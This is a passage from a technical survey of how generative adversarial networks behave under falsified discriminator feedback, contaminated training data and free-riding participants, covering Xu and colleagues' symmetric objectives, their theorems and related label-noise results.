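If the score D is above the flip probability p, the loss falls as D rises, so the generator learns to make the sample more realistic. If D is below p, the loss rises with D, and the generator learns to make the sample less realistic.

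At p = 0.1 and D = 0.01, the true reports contribute about −0.9 to the slope and the flipped reports contribute 10. The one report in ten that is false therefore has about eleven times the effect of the other nine combined. This happens because the honest loss is nearly flat for obvious fakes, while the flipped loss is very steep. Keeping scores away from zero, for example by limiting the size of the discriminator's weights, reduces the damage.

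In the fair-coin example, the score for heads never falls below one third, even if the generator produces nothing else. With the discriminator fixed, the average loss on heads exceeds the average loss on tails by

(1 − p) log(q/(1 − q)) − log((0.5 + q)/(1.5 − q)).

This is positive for every q between 0.5 and 1 if p is below one half. The generator will therefore move back towards the fair coin from any such q if the discriminator returns to its optimum before each small generator step. At q = 0.99 and p = 0.1, for instance, the average loss is −0.48 on heads and −3.54 on tails, so the next step makes tails more common. In the table, however, the objective is lower at 0.999 than at 0.99, which would favour more heads. The difference comes from the flipped scores of real tails, which count towards the objective but don't affect the generator while the discriminator is fixed.

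Training fails if the generator produces something that the data almost never contain. Suppose the real coin lands on its edge once in a million tosses and the generator's coin does so once in a hundred. The optimal discriminator gives an edge a score of about 0.0001. At p = 0.1, the average loss is lower on an edge (−0.92) than on any other result (−0.70), so the next step makes edges more common. With further small steps, the generator settles at about 70 per cent edges. It reaches the true rate only if it starts with fewer than about one edge in a thousand tosses. If the real coin lands on its edge once in a billion tosses, the generator settles at about 89 per cent, and if the real coin never does so, the generator eventually produces only edges.

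An untrained image generator is more like this second coin than the first, because its early outputs look nothing like the data. The collapse in Lemma 1 can therefore also happen in ordinary alternating training, although it depends on both the flip probability and how implausible the generator's samples are.

### A different loss, or a known flip probability

Goodfellow and colleagues' suggested alternative is to train the generator to minimise −log D. Under flips, the average loss of a generated sample becomes −(1 − p) log D − p log(1 − D), and its slope is

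(D − (1 − p)) / (D(1 − D)).

The reversal now occurs only when D exceeds 1 − p. At p = 0.1, the generator learns to make each sample more realistic until its score reaches 0.9. In the coin example, the average loss is now about 8.3 when the coin lands on its edge and about 0.7 otherwise, so edge landings become rarer. The generator also cannot drive the loss to minus infinity.

Lemma 1 applies to the original minimax objective but not to the −log D loss. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended −log D for practical use, so the lemma does not cover many GANs that people would call standard. An experiment in which a standard GAN collapses is direct evidence for the lemma only if it used the original loss.

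The alternative loss can also fail on outcomes that the generator has almost stopped producing, because the optimal discriminator gives them scores close to 1. With a fair coin and p = 0.1, training restores the balance unless tails make up less than about one in 59,000 of the generator's tosses, in which case it makes them even rarer. At p = 0.4, that threshold rises to about 12 per cent. Honest feedback would restore the balance even below these thresholds.

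A generator that knows p can keep the original loss and correct for the flips, just as one can recover the true share of yeses from a respondent who reverses one answer in five. When it receives a score y, it uses

[(1 − p) log(1 − y) − p log y] / (1 − 2p)

in place of log(1 − y). If y equals D with probability 1 − p and 1 − D with probability p, the terms in log D cancel and the average is exactly log(1 − D). The correction becomes less reliable as p approaches one half, because dividing by 1 − 2p magnifies random variation. A discriminator that blurred its scores for the sake of privacy could publish p and make this correction possible, but a saboteur would have no reason to. Xu and colleagues' own remedy, a class of symmetric objectives, does not require the generator to know p.

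## 2018: objectives that survive any mostly honest adversary

The flipping adversary can falsify a score in only one way. Xu and colleagues wanted a GAN that could also withstand other falsifications, so they defined a general family of adversaries and looked for objectives that work against all of them.

### The formal definition

A perturbation, ψ, is a differentiable function that turns one score between 0 and 1 into another. Definition 2 in the paper defines an adversary, Φ, as a probability distribution over finitely many perturbations ψ₁, ψ₂, …, ψ_L. When the discriminator outputs a score y, the adversary picks perturbation ψᵢ with probability pᵢ and passes ψᵢ(y) to the generator.

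An adversary is mostly honest under Definition 3 if it assigns the function ψ(y) = y a probability above 0.5. If ψ₁ is this function, p₁ is the honesty probability. For the flipping adversary, L is 2, ψ₂(y) is 1 − y, and p₁ is 1 − p. Another mostly honest adversary might report the true score six times in ten, its square twice in ten, and 0.5 the rest of the time.

Xu and colleagues restrict the adversary in this way because no GAN could learn if the adversary always replaced its feedback with random noise. They call a GAN robust if it learns the data distribution despite a mostly honest adversary.

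### Symmetric objectives

The standard GAN applies a logarithm to each score. Xu and colleagues allow other functions, f_D for the discriminator and f_G for the generator. The discriminator maximises

E_data[f_D(D)] + E_G[f_D(1 − D)],

and the generator minimises the same expression with f_G in place of f_D and the adversary's report Φ(D) in place of D.

Their remedy uses a class of functions that they call H. A function f belongs to H if it is strictly increasing and differentiable on [0,1] and satisfies

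f(θ) = −f(1 − θ).

The simplest example is f(θ) = θ − 0.5, which turns a score of 0.9 into 0.4 and a score of 0.1 into −0.4. The logarithm fails the condition because it turns the same scores into −0.105 and −2.303. Every function in H is zero at one half and lies between −f(1) and f(1), so a single report can have only a limited effect, unlike with the logarithm.

Let P again be the density of the real data and Q that of the generator's output. Since f(1 − D) equals −f(D), the discriminator's objective becomes

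E_data[f(D)] − E_G[f(D)] = ∫ f(D(x)) (P(x) − Q(x)) dx.

The discriminator can score each x separately. Its best score is D = 1 where P exceeds Q, because that makes f(D) as large as possible, and D = 0 where Q exceeds P. Where P and Q are equal, all scores are equally good. This is Lemma 4 in the paper.

The optimal discriminator therefore shows only whether an outcome is more common in the data or in the generator's output, and no longer estimates a probability. For a fair coin and a generator that produces heads with probability 0.6, the standard discriminator scores heads at 0.45 and tails at 0.56. Under Lemma 4, heads scores 0 and tails scores 1, and the scores would be the same if the generator produced heads with probability 0.5001.

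### Theorems 5 and 6

Xu and colleagues prove robustness for two combinations of functions. In Theorem 5, the discriminator keeps the logarithm and f_G comes from H, while in Theorem 6 both functions come from H. In both cases, given the optimal discriminator, the optimal generator reproduces the data distribution exactly.

Theorem 6 holds for every mostly honest adversary, with no further conditions on the perturbations. For Theorem 5, every perturbation must satisfy one of these conditions:

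- ψ is non-decreasing, and ψ(½) = ½.
- ψ is non-increasing, ψ(½) = ½, and ψ(θ) + θ is at least 1 for θ above ½ and at most 1 for θ below ½.

The second condition allows an exact flip but nothing more extreme. A true score of 0.6 can become 0.4 or 0.45, but not 0.3.

### Where the threshold of one half enters

The two proofs start in the same way. With f_G in H, the generator's objective is a weighted sum over the perturbations:

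V = Σ pᵢ (E_data[f(ψᵢ(D))] − E_G[f(ψᵢ(D))]),

where f is short for f_G. Xu and colleagues split this into V₁ + V₂, where

V₁ = (p₁ − p₂ − … − p_L) (E_data[f(D)] − E_G[f(D)])

and V₂ is the sum, over the false perturbations i = 2, …, L, of

pᵢ (E_data[f(ψᵢ(D)) + f(D)] − E_G[f(ψᵢ(D)) + f(D)]).

The split matches each false report with an honest one. V₂ contains the matched pairs, and V₁ contains the honest reports left over. Since the probabilities add up to one, the share left over is 2p₁ − 1. This is positive only if p₁ is above one half, and the proof uses that threshold nowhere else.

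If the generator matches the data, every average over real samples equals the corresponding average over generated samples, so V₁ and V₂ are both zero. It remains to show that any other generator has V₁ > 0 and V₂ ≥ 0.

For V₁, consider the product f(D)(P − Q). Where P exceeds Q, the optimal discriminator's score is above one half, so both factors are positive. Where Q exceeds P, both are negative. The product is positive in both cases, so its integral is positive too.

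For V₂, Theorem 6 relies on the honest scores being 0 or 1. Where P exceeds Q, the honest score is 1, and a matched pair contributes f(ψᵢ(1)) + f(1). This equals f(ψᵢ(1)) − f(0), which cannot be negative because f is increasing and no report can be below 0. Where Q exceeds P, the pair's contribution cannot be positive, by the same reasoning. A false report can therefore at most cancel one honest report.

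In Theorem 5, the honest score might be only 0.6, and a false report of 0.1 would outweigh it. The conditions on the perturbations rule this out. The proof uses only two inequalities, which both conditions imply: ψ(D) is at least 1 − D when D is above one half, and at most 1 − D when D is below one half.

### How much of the signal remains

A shorter argument, which is not Xu and colleagues' own, proves Theorem 6 and also shows how much signal survives. Under Lemma 4, the report produced by ψᵢ is ψᵢ(1) wherever P exceeds Q and ψᵢ(0) wherever Q exceeds P. The integral of P − Q over the region where P is larger is the total variation distance, TV. Over the region where Q is larger, it is −TV. The generator's objective is therefore

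V = TV × Σ pᵢ [f(ψᵢ(1)) − f(ψᵢ(0))].

The honest reports contribute 2p₁f(1) to the sum. Each false perturbation contributes at least −2pᵢf(1), which happens when it exchanges 0 and 1. Hence

V ≥ 2(2p₁ − 1) f(1) × TV.

With f(θ) = θ − 0.5, the right-hand side is (2p₁ − 1) TV. If the adversary reports six scores in ten unchanged and flips the rest, the objective is exactly 0.2 TV, compared with TV under honest feedback. For the coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, the objective is 0.02 instead of 0.1.

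At p₁ = 0.5, the flipping adversary reduces the objective to zero for every generator, so the true distribution scores the same as any other. Below 0.5, the objective is lowest when the generator's output has nothing in common with the data. The threshold in Definition 3 is therefore the lowest possible for a guarantee that covers every perturbation.

Most perturbations do less damage than a flip. If the adversary reports 0.5 in four cases out of ten instead of flipping the score, the objective is 0.6 TV. Squaring the score or taking its square root has no effect, because both leave 0 and 1 unchanged.

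In this formula, the adversary multiplies the TV of every generator by the same positive number, so it cannot change which of two generators does better. If a network is too small to reproduce the data exactly, the closest approximation it can produce, measured in TV, still minimises the objective.

A symmetric objective also improves individual training steps. With the original logarithmic loss, flipped feedback reverses the generator's step for any sample whose score is below the flip probability p. With a symmetric objective, the average loss on a generated sample with score D is −(1 − 2p) f(D). This loss always falls as D rises, so flips make the step smaller without reversing it.

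### What the conditions of Theorem 5 exclude

A perturbation that goes further than an exact flip can defeat the combination in Theorem 5 even if the adversary is honest 80 per cent of the time. Suppose the remaining reports are 1 for every score below one half and 0 for every score above it. (This function jumps, but a differentiable one can come as close to it as needed.) In the coin example, the standard discriminator scores heads at 0.4545 and tails at 0.5556. The average reports are then

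heads: 0.8 × 0.4545 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.564

tails: 0.8 × 0.5556 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.444.

Heads now look more realistic than tails, even though the generator already produces too many heads. With f(θ) = θ − 0.5, the generator's objective is −0.012, lower than the fair coin's zero. Under Theorem 6, the honest scores would be 0 for heads and 1 for tails, the average reports would be 0.2 and 0.8, and the objective would be 0.06.

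The other condition is stricter than necessary. Squaring a score is a non-decreasing perturbation that is harmless, but Theorem 5 does not cover it because it turns one half into one quarter. The value of ψ at one half does not matter, since adding a constant to every report does not change the difference between the averages over real and generated samples. Any non-decreasing perturbation keeps the scores in order and contributes a term that is at least zero.

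An adversary that uses only non-decreasing perturbations therefore cannot mislead the generator if its honesty probability is above zero. A discriminator that compressed its scores towards one half to protect private data would be an example. The threshold of one half matters only when some perturbations reverse the order of the scores.

Xu and colleagues describe the combination in Theorem 6 as significantly stronger and recommend using functions from H instead of the logarithm. The combination also gives a larger signal than the objective in Theorem 5 when the generator is close to the true distribution. For f_G(θ) = θ − 0.5 and flips, the objective in Theorem 5 is (2p₁ − 1) times half the integral of (P − Q)²/(P + Q). In the coin example, half the integral is 0.0101, about a tenth of the TV, because the standard discriminator's scores move towards one half as the generator improves.

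### Symmetric losses in label-noise theory

Researchers who study classification from mislabelled examples had already found the same symmetry. A loss function, L, measures how badly a classifier's output fits a label. Manwani and Sastry (2011), in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization*, showed that a classifier with the lowest 0–1 loss, which counts mistakes, withstands wrong labels better than classifiers trained on other common losses. Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, extended the result to every loss that satisfies

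L(output, +1) + L(output, −1) = K,

where K is the same positive constant for every possible output.

Their proof for random flips takes one line. If each label is wrong with probability η, the average loss of a classifier with true average loss R is

(1 − η)R + η(K − R) = (1 − 2η)R + ηK.

As long as η is below one half, the classifier with the lowest R also has the lowest loss on the noisy data. For the 0–1 loss, K is 1, and the expression is the disagreement rate that Angluin and Laird used in 1988. The sigmoid, ramp and probit losses, which are more gradual versions of the 0–1 loss, also satisfy the condition. The hinge and exponential losses, which are standard in other learning methods, don't satisfy it.

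In a GAN, the discriminator's labels are "real" and "generated". With a function from H, the loss on a real sample is −f(D), and the loss on a generated one is f(D). The two losses sum to zero, and adding f(1) to both gives a non-negative loss of the kind Ghosh and colleagues consider. Replacing D with 1 − D changes the objective in the same way as swapping the two labels. The flipping case of Xu and colleagues' theorems is therefore the earlier result on symmetric losses in another setting. Their revised paper does not cite that earlier work, and it also covers arbitrary perturbations, not just label flips.

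Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, showed that the symmetry condition is also necessary for a strong form of robustness. A learner that knows the flip rate can correct its loss for it, as a generator that knows p does with the logarithmic loss. A loss is robust in this sense if, at every flip rate below one half, the correction never changes which of two classifiers is better, even when the classifiers give random outputs. Only losses whose two values sum to a constant have this property. For a symmetric objective, the correction divides the loss by 1 − 2p, which is why the generator does not need to know p.

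They also proved that, apart from scaling and added constants, the only convex loss with this property is the "unhinged" loss, which is a straight line. A convex loss never curves downwards, which makes it easier to minimise. The GAN objective with f(θ) = θ − 0.5 corresponds to the unhinged loss. If the classifier's output must stay between −B and B, the best output under this loss is always B or −B, just as Lemma 4 gives scores of 0 or 1.

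Logarithmic losses cause less trouble in classification if the classifier can take any form and has unlimited data. Van Rooyen and colleagues show that flipping labels at rate ρ changes the probability η of a positive label to (1 − 2ρ)η + ρ. At ρ = 0.2, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74, which is still above one half, so the classifier makes the same decision. A GAN's generator minimises an average rather than reducing each score to a yes-or-no decision. The logarithm can give one false score unlimited weight in that average, so unlimited capacity does not protect the generator.

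### Why recovery is exact here but not under malicious noise

Under malicious noise, a learner that outputs a deterministic rule cannot guarantee an error below 0.11, even when its feedback is honest with probability 0.9. Under Theorem 6, the generator recovers the data distribution exactly whenever the probability of honest feedback is above one half.

One reason is that a mostly honest adversary cannot alter the samples from which the discriminator learns P and Q, whereas the malicious adversary put invented violinists into the official's sample. If a mostly honest adversary could replace one real example in ten, the discriminator would compare the generator's output with a contaminated mixture. The generator would then learn that mixture even from honest feedback, and the mixture's total variation distance from the true distribution could be as high as 0.1.

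The size of the reports also matters, because functions in H limit the effect of a false report and the honest reports in Theorem 6 already reach that limit. The adversary therefore needs at least as many false reports as honest ones to cancel the signal.

Finally, a mostly honest adversary cannot save its false reports for particular samples, as the malicious adversary did for the violinists. At p₁ = 0.9, nine in ten reports about any kind of sample are true on average.

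### Honesty at each query

This last restriction is essential. Suppose a region A contains 10 per cent of the real data, and an adversary flips every score in A and none outside it. This adversary reports honestly on 90 per cent of the real data, but it is not mostly honest under Definition 3, because whether it flips a score depends on the sample.

Now suppose that the generator puts all its output on a tiny part of A that contains almost none of the real data. The optimal discriminator gives these samples a score of 0 and almost all real data a score of 1. After the adversary's flips, the generated samples score 1, the real data in A score 0, and the other 90 per cent of the real data score 1. With a symmetric objective, the generator's value is

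0.9 f(1) + 0.1 f(0) − f(1) = −0.2 f(1),

since f(0) = −f(1). A perfect generator has a value of 0, so the generator does better by collapsing. All its own samples are in A, and every report it receives about them is false.

This works only if the generator collapses within A. A generator that reproduces the data in A in their correct proportions and produces nothing else has a value of zero, the same as the true distribution. A generator that is perfect outside A and puts the remaining 10 per cent of its output on a tiny part of A is nearly correct, but it reaches −0.2 f(1), the same value as the collapsed generator.

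If A contains a share a of the real data, the lowest value is −2a f(1), so a region of any positive size makes the truth suboptimal. Even an average honesty of 99 per cent would not guarantee that the truth is optimal.

The honesty probability does not have to be the same everywhere, however. The argument for the quantitative bound still works if it varies from sample to sample, and even if the adversary chooses its false report after seeing the sample, provided that it does not treat real and generated copies of the same sample differently. If the honesty probability is at least p_min at every sample, then

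V ≥ 2(2p_min − 1) f(1) × TV,

and the truth remains the only optimum whenever p_min is above one half.

Ghosh and colleagues found a similar condition for classifiers. If the flip rate depends on the input, their theorem requires the rate to be below one half at every input and the best classifier to have zero loss on clean data. Otherwise, training may trade more errors where the labels are noisy for fewer where they are reliable. If the lowest clean loss is ε and the highest flip rate is η_max, the classifier learned from noisy labels has a clean loss of at most ε/(1 − 2η_max), which is 5ε when η_max is 40 per cent. The generator has no such trade-off under the ideal conditions of Theorem 6, because matching the true distribution removes the difference between P and Q at every sample.

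### From an ideal discriminator to a trained one

Both theorems assume that the generator can produce the data distribution and that the discriminator is optimal for every generator, which requires unlimited capacity and complete training. They describe averages over infinitely many samples and reports, and Xu and colleagues give no bound on the number of samples or training steps. The usual calculation for averages suggests that when a signal shrinks to 2p₁ − 1 times its size, detecting it takes about 1/(2p₁ − 1)² times as many reports, or 25 times as many at p₁ = 0.6. Angluin and Laird's sample size contains the same factor.

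Even with honest feedback, the optimal discriminator in Theorem 6 is poorly suited to training a neural network. The generator learns from the gradient of the discriminator's score, which is zero almost everywhere because the discriminator outputs only 0 or 1.

Standard GANs have this problem when real and generated samples do not overlap. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) proved that a perfect discriminator then exists whose gradient is zero on both sets of samples. They also proved that, with the original loss, the generator's gradient vanishes as the discriminator approaches this perfect one. In an experiment, they trained an image GAN for 1, 10 and 25 epochs (passes through the data), froze the generator and trained a discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy reached 100 per cent, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even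 against the good images from the 25-epoch generator. Under Lemma 4, the ideal discriminator is flat even when the two distributions overlap.

In *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination*, Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues (2025) derived an objective from the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve in telling real samples from generated ones. With equal numbers of real and generated samples, this objective is half the one that f(θ) = θ − 0.5 gives in Theorem 6. They too find that the optimal discriminator outputs 0 or 1 and that the generator minimises TV.

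They trained this GAN with honest feedback on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and measured the results by Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones. After 20 epochs, the distance was above 300. Adding a penalty that controlled how steeply the discriminator's score could change between real and generated images reduced the distance to 44.2. The penalty applied to the raw score, before conversion to the range from 0 to 1. They saw similar improvements on photographs of faces and bedrooms.

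Limiting the discriminator's slope restores useful gradients but removes a condition that Theorem 6 depends on. Suppose that real and generated samples lie 0.1 apart, and that the discriminator's score can change by no more than the distance between two samples. The scores can then differ by at most 0.1, for example 0.55 for real samples and 0.45 for generated ones. An adversary that flips one score in five shrinks the average difference to 0.06. If it instead replaces one score in five with 0 when the score is high and 1 when it is low, the average reports are 0.44 for the real samples and 0.56 for the generated ones, and the generator learns to move away from the data. The same can happen with any trained discriminator whose scores stay near one half.

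### The link to Wasserstein GANs

With f(θ) = θ − 0.5, the constants in Xu and colleagues' objective cancel, which leaves E_data[D] − E_G[D], the same difference of averages that the Wasserstein GAN uses. Xu and colleagues suggest that belonging to their robust class might help explain why the Wasserstein GAN performs well in practice.

They acknowledge two differences between the models. A Wasserstein GAN's discriminator, or critic, outputs an unrestricted number instead of a score between 0 and 1. It must also be Lipschitz, which means that its outputs for two samples cannot differ by more than a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Arjovsky and colleagues enforce this by keeping every weight in the critic within a small range, a method they call "clearly terrible". The Lipschitz limit makes the objective a measure of the Wasserstein distance, so the generator receives a useful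 gradient even when its samples do not overlap with the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the limit does not make the training problem convex or guarantee that a neural critic finds the best possible scores.

Both differences affect robustness. An adversary that reverses the sign of a Wasserstein critic's score with probability p multiplies the generator's objective by 1 − 2p, so the truth is still the optimum when p is below one half. But if scores have no limit, an adversary that is honest four times out of five can report −10 times the true score the rest of the time. The average report is then 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 times the true score, so the generator learns to move away from the data.

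Xu and colleagues also propose a version of their class for unrestricted scores, in which f is strictly increasing and differentiable and satisfies f(θ) = −f(−θ). They support this extension with experiments but do not prove a counterpart to Theorem 6.

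## 2018 to 2022: experiments on GANs with false feedback

Theorem 6 assumes a perfect discriminator. Xu and colleagues tested whether symmetric objectives also work with ordinary discriminators by training small GANs in the usual alternating way, with an adversary placed between the generator and the discriminator.

The experiments compared the standard GAN with several "robust" GANs, in which both networks used the same function from H. One function was a straight line, and the others were steeper or flatter around one half. The standard GAN used the original loss, log(1 − D), so a collapse in these experiments is direct evidence for Lemma 1. The experiments did not test the alternative loss, −log D.

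### Eight clusters of points

The first task was to reproduce points in a plane drawn from eight Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters spaced evenly around a circle. GANs often learn only some of the clusters in such data, a failure known as mode collapse. Xu and colleagues counted a run as a success only if the generator learned all eight. They ran each setting ten times, with the adversary flipping scores with probability 0, 0.2 or 0.4.

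They also clipped the discriminator's weights to a small range, as in the original Wasserstein GAN. In their typical results with a range of −0.1 to 0.1, the robust GAN learned all eight clusters even at p = 0.4, whereas the standard GAN did not. When they varied the range, the robust GANs succeeded across more settings than the standard GANs. Wherever a robust GAN could learn without flips, it could also learn with them. Very tight clipping left the discriminator too weak to train the generator in either kind of GAN.

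In a successful robust GAN, the discriminator's scores settled at about 0.85, rather than 0.5, for both real and generated points. This fits Lemma 4, which allows any score once the two distributions match.

Xu and colleagues trained every model for 50,000 steps without flips, 100,000 steps at p = 0.2 and 180,000 steps at p = 0.4. Comparisons between objectives at the same p are fair, but the claim that robust GANs learn as reliably with flips as without them depends on 3.6 times as much training at p = 0.4. Successful runs with more flips also took more steps on average.

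Even so, 3.6 is far below the factor of 25 that the usual calculation for averages gives at p = 0.4, probably because each step used a batch of 512 points. If the adversary draws separately for each point, it flips about 205 scores per batch, with a standard deviation of 11, and false reports outnumber true ones in only a few batches per million. Most of the averaging then happens within a single step. The flips shrink the average signal to a fifth of its normal size, but Adam, the optimiser that updated the generator, adjusts its step size to the size of recent gradients, which offsets much of the reduction.

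### Handwritten digits

The second task used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, and a more varied adversary. The adversary reported the true score D with probability 0.7, and 1 − D, √D or D² with probability 0.1 each. A run succeeded if the generator produced all ten digits equally often, which Xu and colleagues checked with a separate classifier.

Without an adversary or clipping, both kinds of GAN learned the digits. With the adversary and no clipping, the standard GAN appeared to always generate the same image, while the robust GANs still produced every digit. Clipping helped the standard GAN only within a narrow range of thresholds. With the adversary, the standard GAN failed in all ten runs at every threshold above 0.1.

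Plots of the discriminator's scores show that, without clipping, the scores stayed at extreme values for a long time. The generator's gradients exploded, and training ended in numerical errors after about 15,000 steps. The gradients exploded because the flipped logarithmic loss is steep near zero. At a score of 0.0001, the flipped reports contribute about 1,000 to the average slope, compared with 10 at a score of 0.01.

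This adversary is weaker than the worst adversary with the same honesty probability of 0.7. Against the ideal discriminator of Theorem 6, squares and square roots have no effect, so only the flips, which occur 10 per cent of the time, do harm. With f(θ) = θ − 0.5, the generator's objective is 0.8 times the total variation distance, whereas the worst adversary would reduce it to 0.4 times that distance.

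A trained discriminator also gives scores between 0 and 1. The two extra perturbations change these scores but keep them in order. They also make little difference to the standard GAN, whose training step reverses for scores below about 0.097 under the full adversary and below 0.1 under flips alone. The MNIST experiment is therefore close to a test of 10 per cent flips. This makes it easier for the robust GANs than the Gaussian experiment, and makes the standard GAN's collapse more striking.

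### Why clipping protects the standard GAN

On the Gaussian data, a clipping threshold of 0.05 made the standard GAN noticeably more resistant to flips, even at p = 0.4. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which at that threshold gave both real and generated points scores near 0.5. Clipping keeps the discriminator's weights small, so its raw output stays near zero, which its last step converts to a score near 0.5.

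The effect is sensitive to the threshold. The discriminator had three hidden layers and therefore four layers of weights. Leaving aside the constants that each layer adds, halving the threshold halves the largest possible contribution of each layer, and so divides the largest possible raw number by 16. This may be why thresholds of 0.1 and 0.05 gave such different results.

Scores near one half protect the generator in two ways. First, they stay above the flip probability, even at p = 0.4, so the training step does not reverse. Second, the logarithm is almost a straight line in this range. Moving from 0.5 to 0.55 raises it by 0.095, and moving from 0.5 to 0.45 lowers it by 0.105. By comparison, moving from 0.5 to 0.9 raises it by 0.59, and moving from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers it by 1.61. A tightly clipped standard GAN therefore behaves much like a GAN with a symmetric objective.

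The protection works against flips, but a mostly honest adversary can still mislead the generator with the extreme reversals that Theorem 5 excludes. Xu and colleagues did not test such an adversary or the combination in Theorem 5, in which only the generator uses a symmetric objective.

### Photographs without an adversary

The third set of experiments used CIFAR-10 to test the version of the class for unrestricted scores. Xu and colleagues started from WGAN-GP, a Wasserstein GAN that penalises the critic for slopes that differ from one instead of clipping its weights. They replaced its linear objective with three curved functions and kept the rest of the code and settings. They compared results by Inception score, which is higher when a classifier labels each generated image with high confidence and the labels vary across images.

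| Objective | Inception score |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP (straight line) | 7.86 ± 0.07 |
| 3 tanh(0.15x) | 7.80 ± 0.09 |
| 5 erf(0.1x) | 7.76 ± 0.07 |
| Square root, with the sign of x | 7.93 ± 0.08 |

The differences are about as large as the margins of error, so the new objectives reduce image quality little, if at all. The experiment had no adversary, so it is not evidence of robustness. The tanh and erf functions level off at 3 and 5, which limits the effect of a single false report. The square root, which had the best score, keeps growing and so does not limit that effect.

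The evidence for robustness comes from a toy problem and from MNIST, both of which were easy even in 2018. Xu and colleagues give the success rates mainly as plots, each based on ten runs. A model that succeeds 74 per cent of the time would succeed in all ten runs about one time in twenty, so small differences between models mean little. But the gap between failing every time and succeeding nearly every time is too large to be chance, and it appeared on both datasets.

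### Wrong labels

Other researchers corrupted GAN training at different points. In *Robustness of conditional GANs to noisy labels*, some of the labels in the training data are wrong. A conditional GAN generates images of a requested class, and it reproduces errors in the labels it learns from. If a fifth of the training images labelled "cat" show dogs, a fifth of the images it generates for "cat" will also show dogs.

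The proposed remedy corrupts the labels of generated images in the same way as those of the real data. A table C gives, for each pair of labels, the probability that the first is changed to the second. The total variation distance between the clean distributions of generated and real data is at most the distance between the corrupted distributions multiplied by a factor that depends on C. So if the generator's output is close to the real data after corruption, it is also close without it.

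For two classes whose labels flip at rate p, this factor is 1/(1 − 2p), or 5 at p = 0.4. Flips shrink a symmetric objective by the inverse factor, 1 − 2p. With more classes, the threshold is no longer one half. If there are ten classes and errors fall evenly on the nine wrong labels, the factor is 3.25 when half the labels are wrong. It becomes infinite at 90 per cent, when all ten labels are equally likely whatever the image shows.

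A second version learns C while training the generator, for cases where C is unknown. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it performed almost as well as the first. Both versions rely on the errors being random, with probabilities that depend only on the true class.

### Contaminated training data

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *On Minimax Optimality of GANs for Robust Mean Estimation*, allow an adversary to replace some of the examples the discriminator learns from, but not to falsify its feedback. They use a model that the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964, in which each example comes from the true distribution with probability 1 − ε and otherwise from any distribution the adversary chooses.

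In the problem Wu and colleagues study, the true data form a Gaussian cloud of known shape, and the generator has to find its centre. They prove that a large family of GANs, including the standard one, can do this with an error of order ε regardless of the number of dimensions, provided that there are enough data and the discriminator has a suitable form. No method can guarantee a better order of error. For the Wasserstein GAN, their simulations suggest that the error grows with the square root of the number of dimensions.

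They then tested several members of the family on 50,000 points in 100 dimensions, with ε = 0.2. The contamination was a second cloud of the same shape at various distances from the first. The table gives the error in the estimated centre, averaged over five runs, for the standard objective and for one that minimises total variation distance. The last column gives the distance from the true centre to the mean of the contaminated distribution.

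| Distance to the second cloud | Standard objective | TV objective | Shift in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 1.42 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 8.49 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 9.56 | 4 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 7.39 | 6 |

Up to a distance of 2, the two clouds overlap so much that neither GAN does better than averaging the data. Neither does the filtering algorithm, a non-GAN method that Wu and colleagues tested for comparison. At larger distances, the second cloud has almost no effect on the GAN trained with the standard objective, so obvious contamination does less damage than subtle contamination.

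The TV objective fails at these larger distances, even though the theory covers it too and its true optimum is still close to the right answer. When the clouds are far apart, a generator centred on the first has a total variation distance of about 0.2 from the data, compared with 0.8 for one centred on the second. The failure therefore comes from the training, which Wu and colleagues found much harder for this objective than for the standard one.

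Apart from constants, this TV objective is the same as the symmetric objective with f(θ) = θ − 0.5. It withstands false feedback but failed on distant contamination, and the logarithmic objective did the reverse, so robustness to corruption at one point in a GAN does not carry over to another.

Rudavskyy and Miri also corrupted the discriminator's data, but designed the false examples to mislead it. One kind, the early-epoch decoy, was a crude image from a barely trained GAN, with small changes that made a discriminator rate it as real. The other, the downgrade decoy, was a real image altered to look fake. The attacker knew the design of the target GAN but not its weights.

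They tested both kinds on four types of GAN and two datasets, MNIST and a similar collection of clothing images, with decoys making up 10 or 20 per cent of the data. They ran each of the 32 combinations 50 times. An attack counted as a success only if it made the output clearly worse than did training on clean data and training on the same share of crude images without the deceptive changes.

Thirteen combinations met this standard: all eight that used WGAN-GP, four that used a conditional GAN with an additional classifier, and one that used the plain Wasserstein GAN. None that used the basic conditional GAN did. Rudavskyy and Miri conclude that more complex loss functions are more vulnerable, but four types of GAN that differ in several respects are too few to isolate the cause. They set aside the defence by Xu and colleagues because it protects the generator, whereas their attack targets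 the discriminator.

### Discriminators without data

False feedback can also come from a discriminator that never learned anything. *MD-GAN* (Hardy, Le Merrer and Sericola, 2018) describes a GAN for data that must stay on separate machines. A server holds the generator, each participant trains a discriminator on its own data, and the server averages their feedback. The participants occasionally swap discriminators so that none becomes too specialised in one set of images.

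Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Attacks and Defenses for Free-Riders in Multi-Discriminator GAN*, studied free-riders, participants who want a good finished generator but have no data to contribute. Free-riders do not intend harm. The simplest kind sends feedback from a discriminator with random weights.

The preprint reports modest harm, but a later version, *Defending Against Free-Riders Attacks in Distributed Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024), reports far more. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) on CIFAR-10 for five honest participants without swapping. Each figure averages three runs.

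| Free-riders | Random weights, 2022 | Random weights, 2024 | Pre-trained, 2024 | Random weights with defence, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 77.6 | 80.1 |
| 1 | 81.7 | 146.5 | 87.6 | 80.5 |
| 2 | 84.9 | 390.9 | 107.1 | 92.6 |
| 3 | 86.1 | 439.0 | 120.1 | 116.0 |
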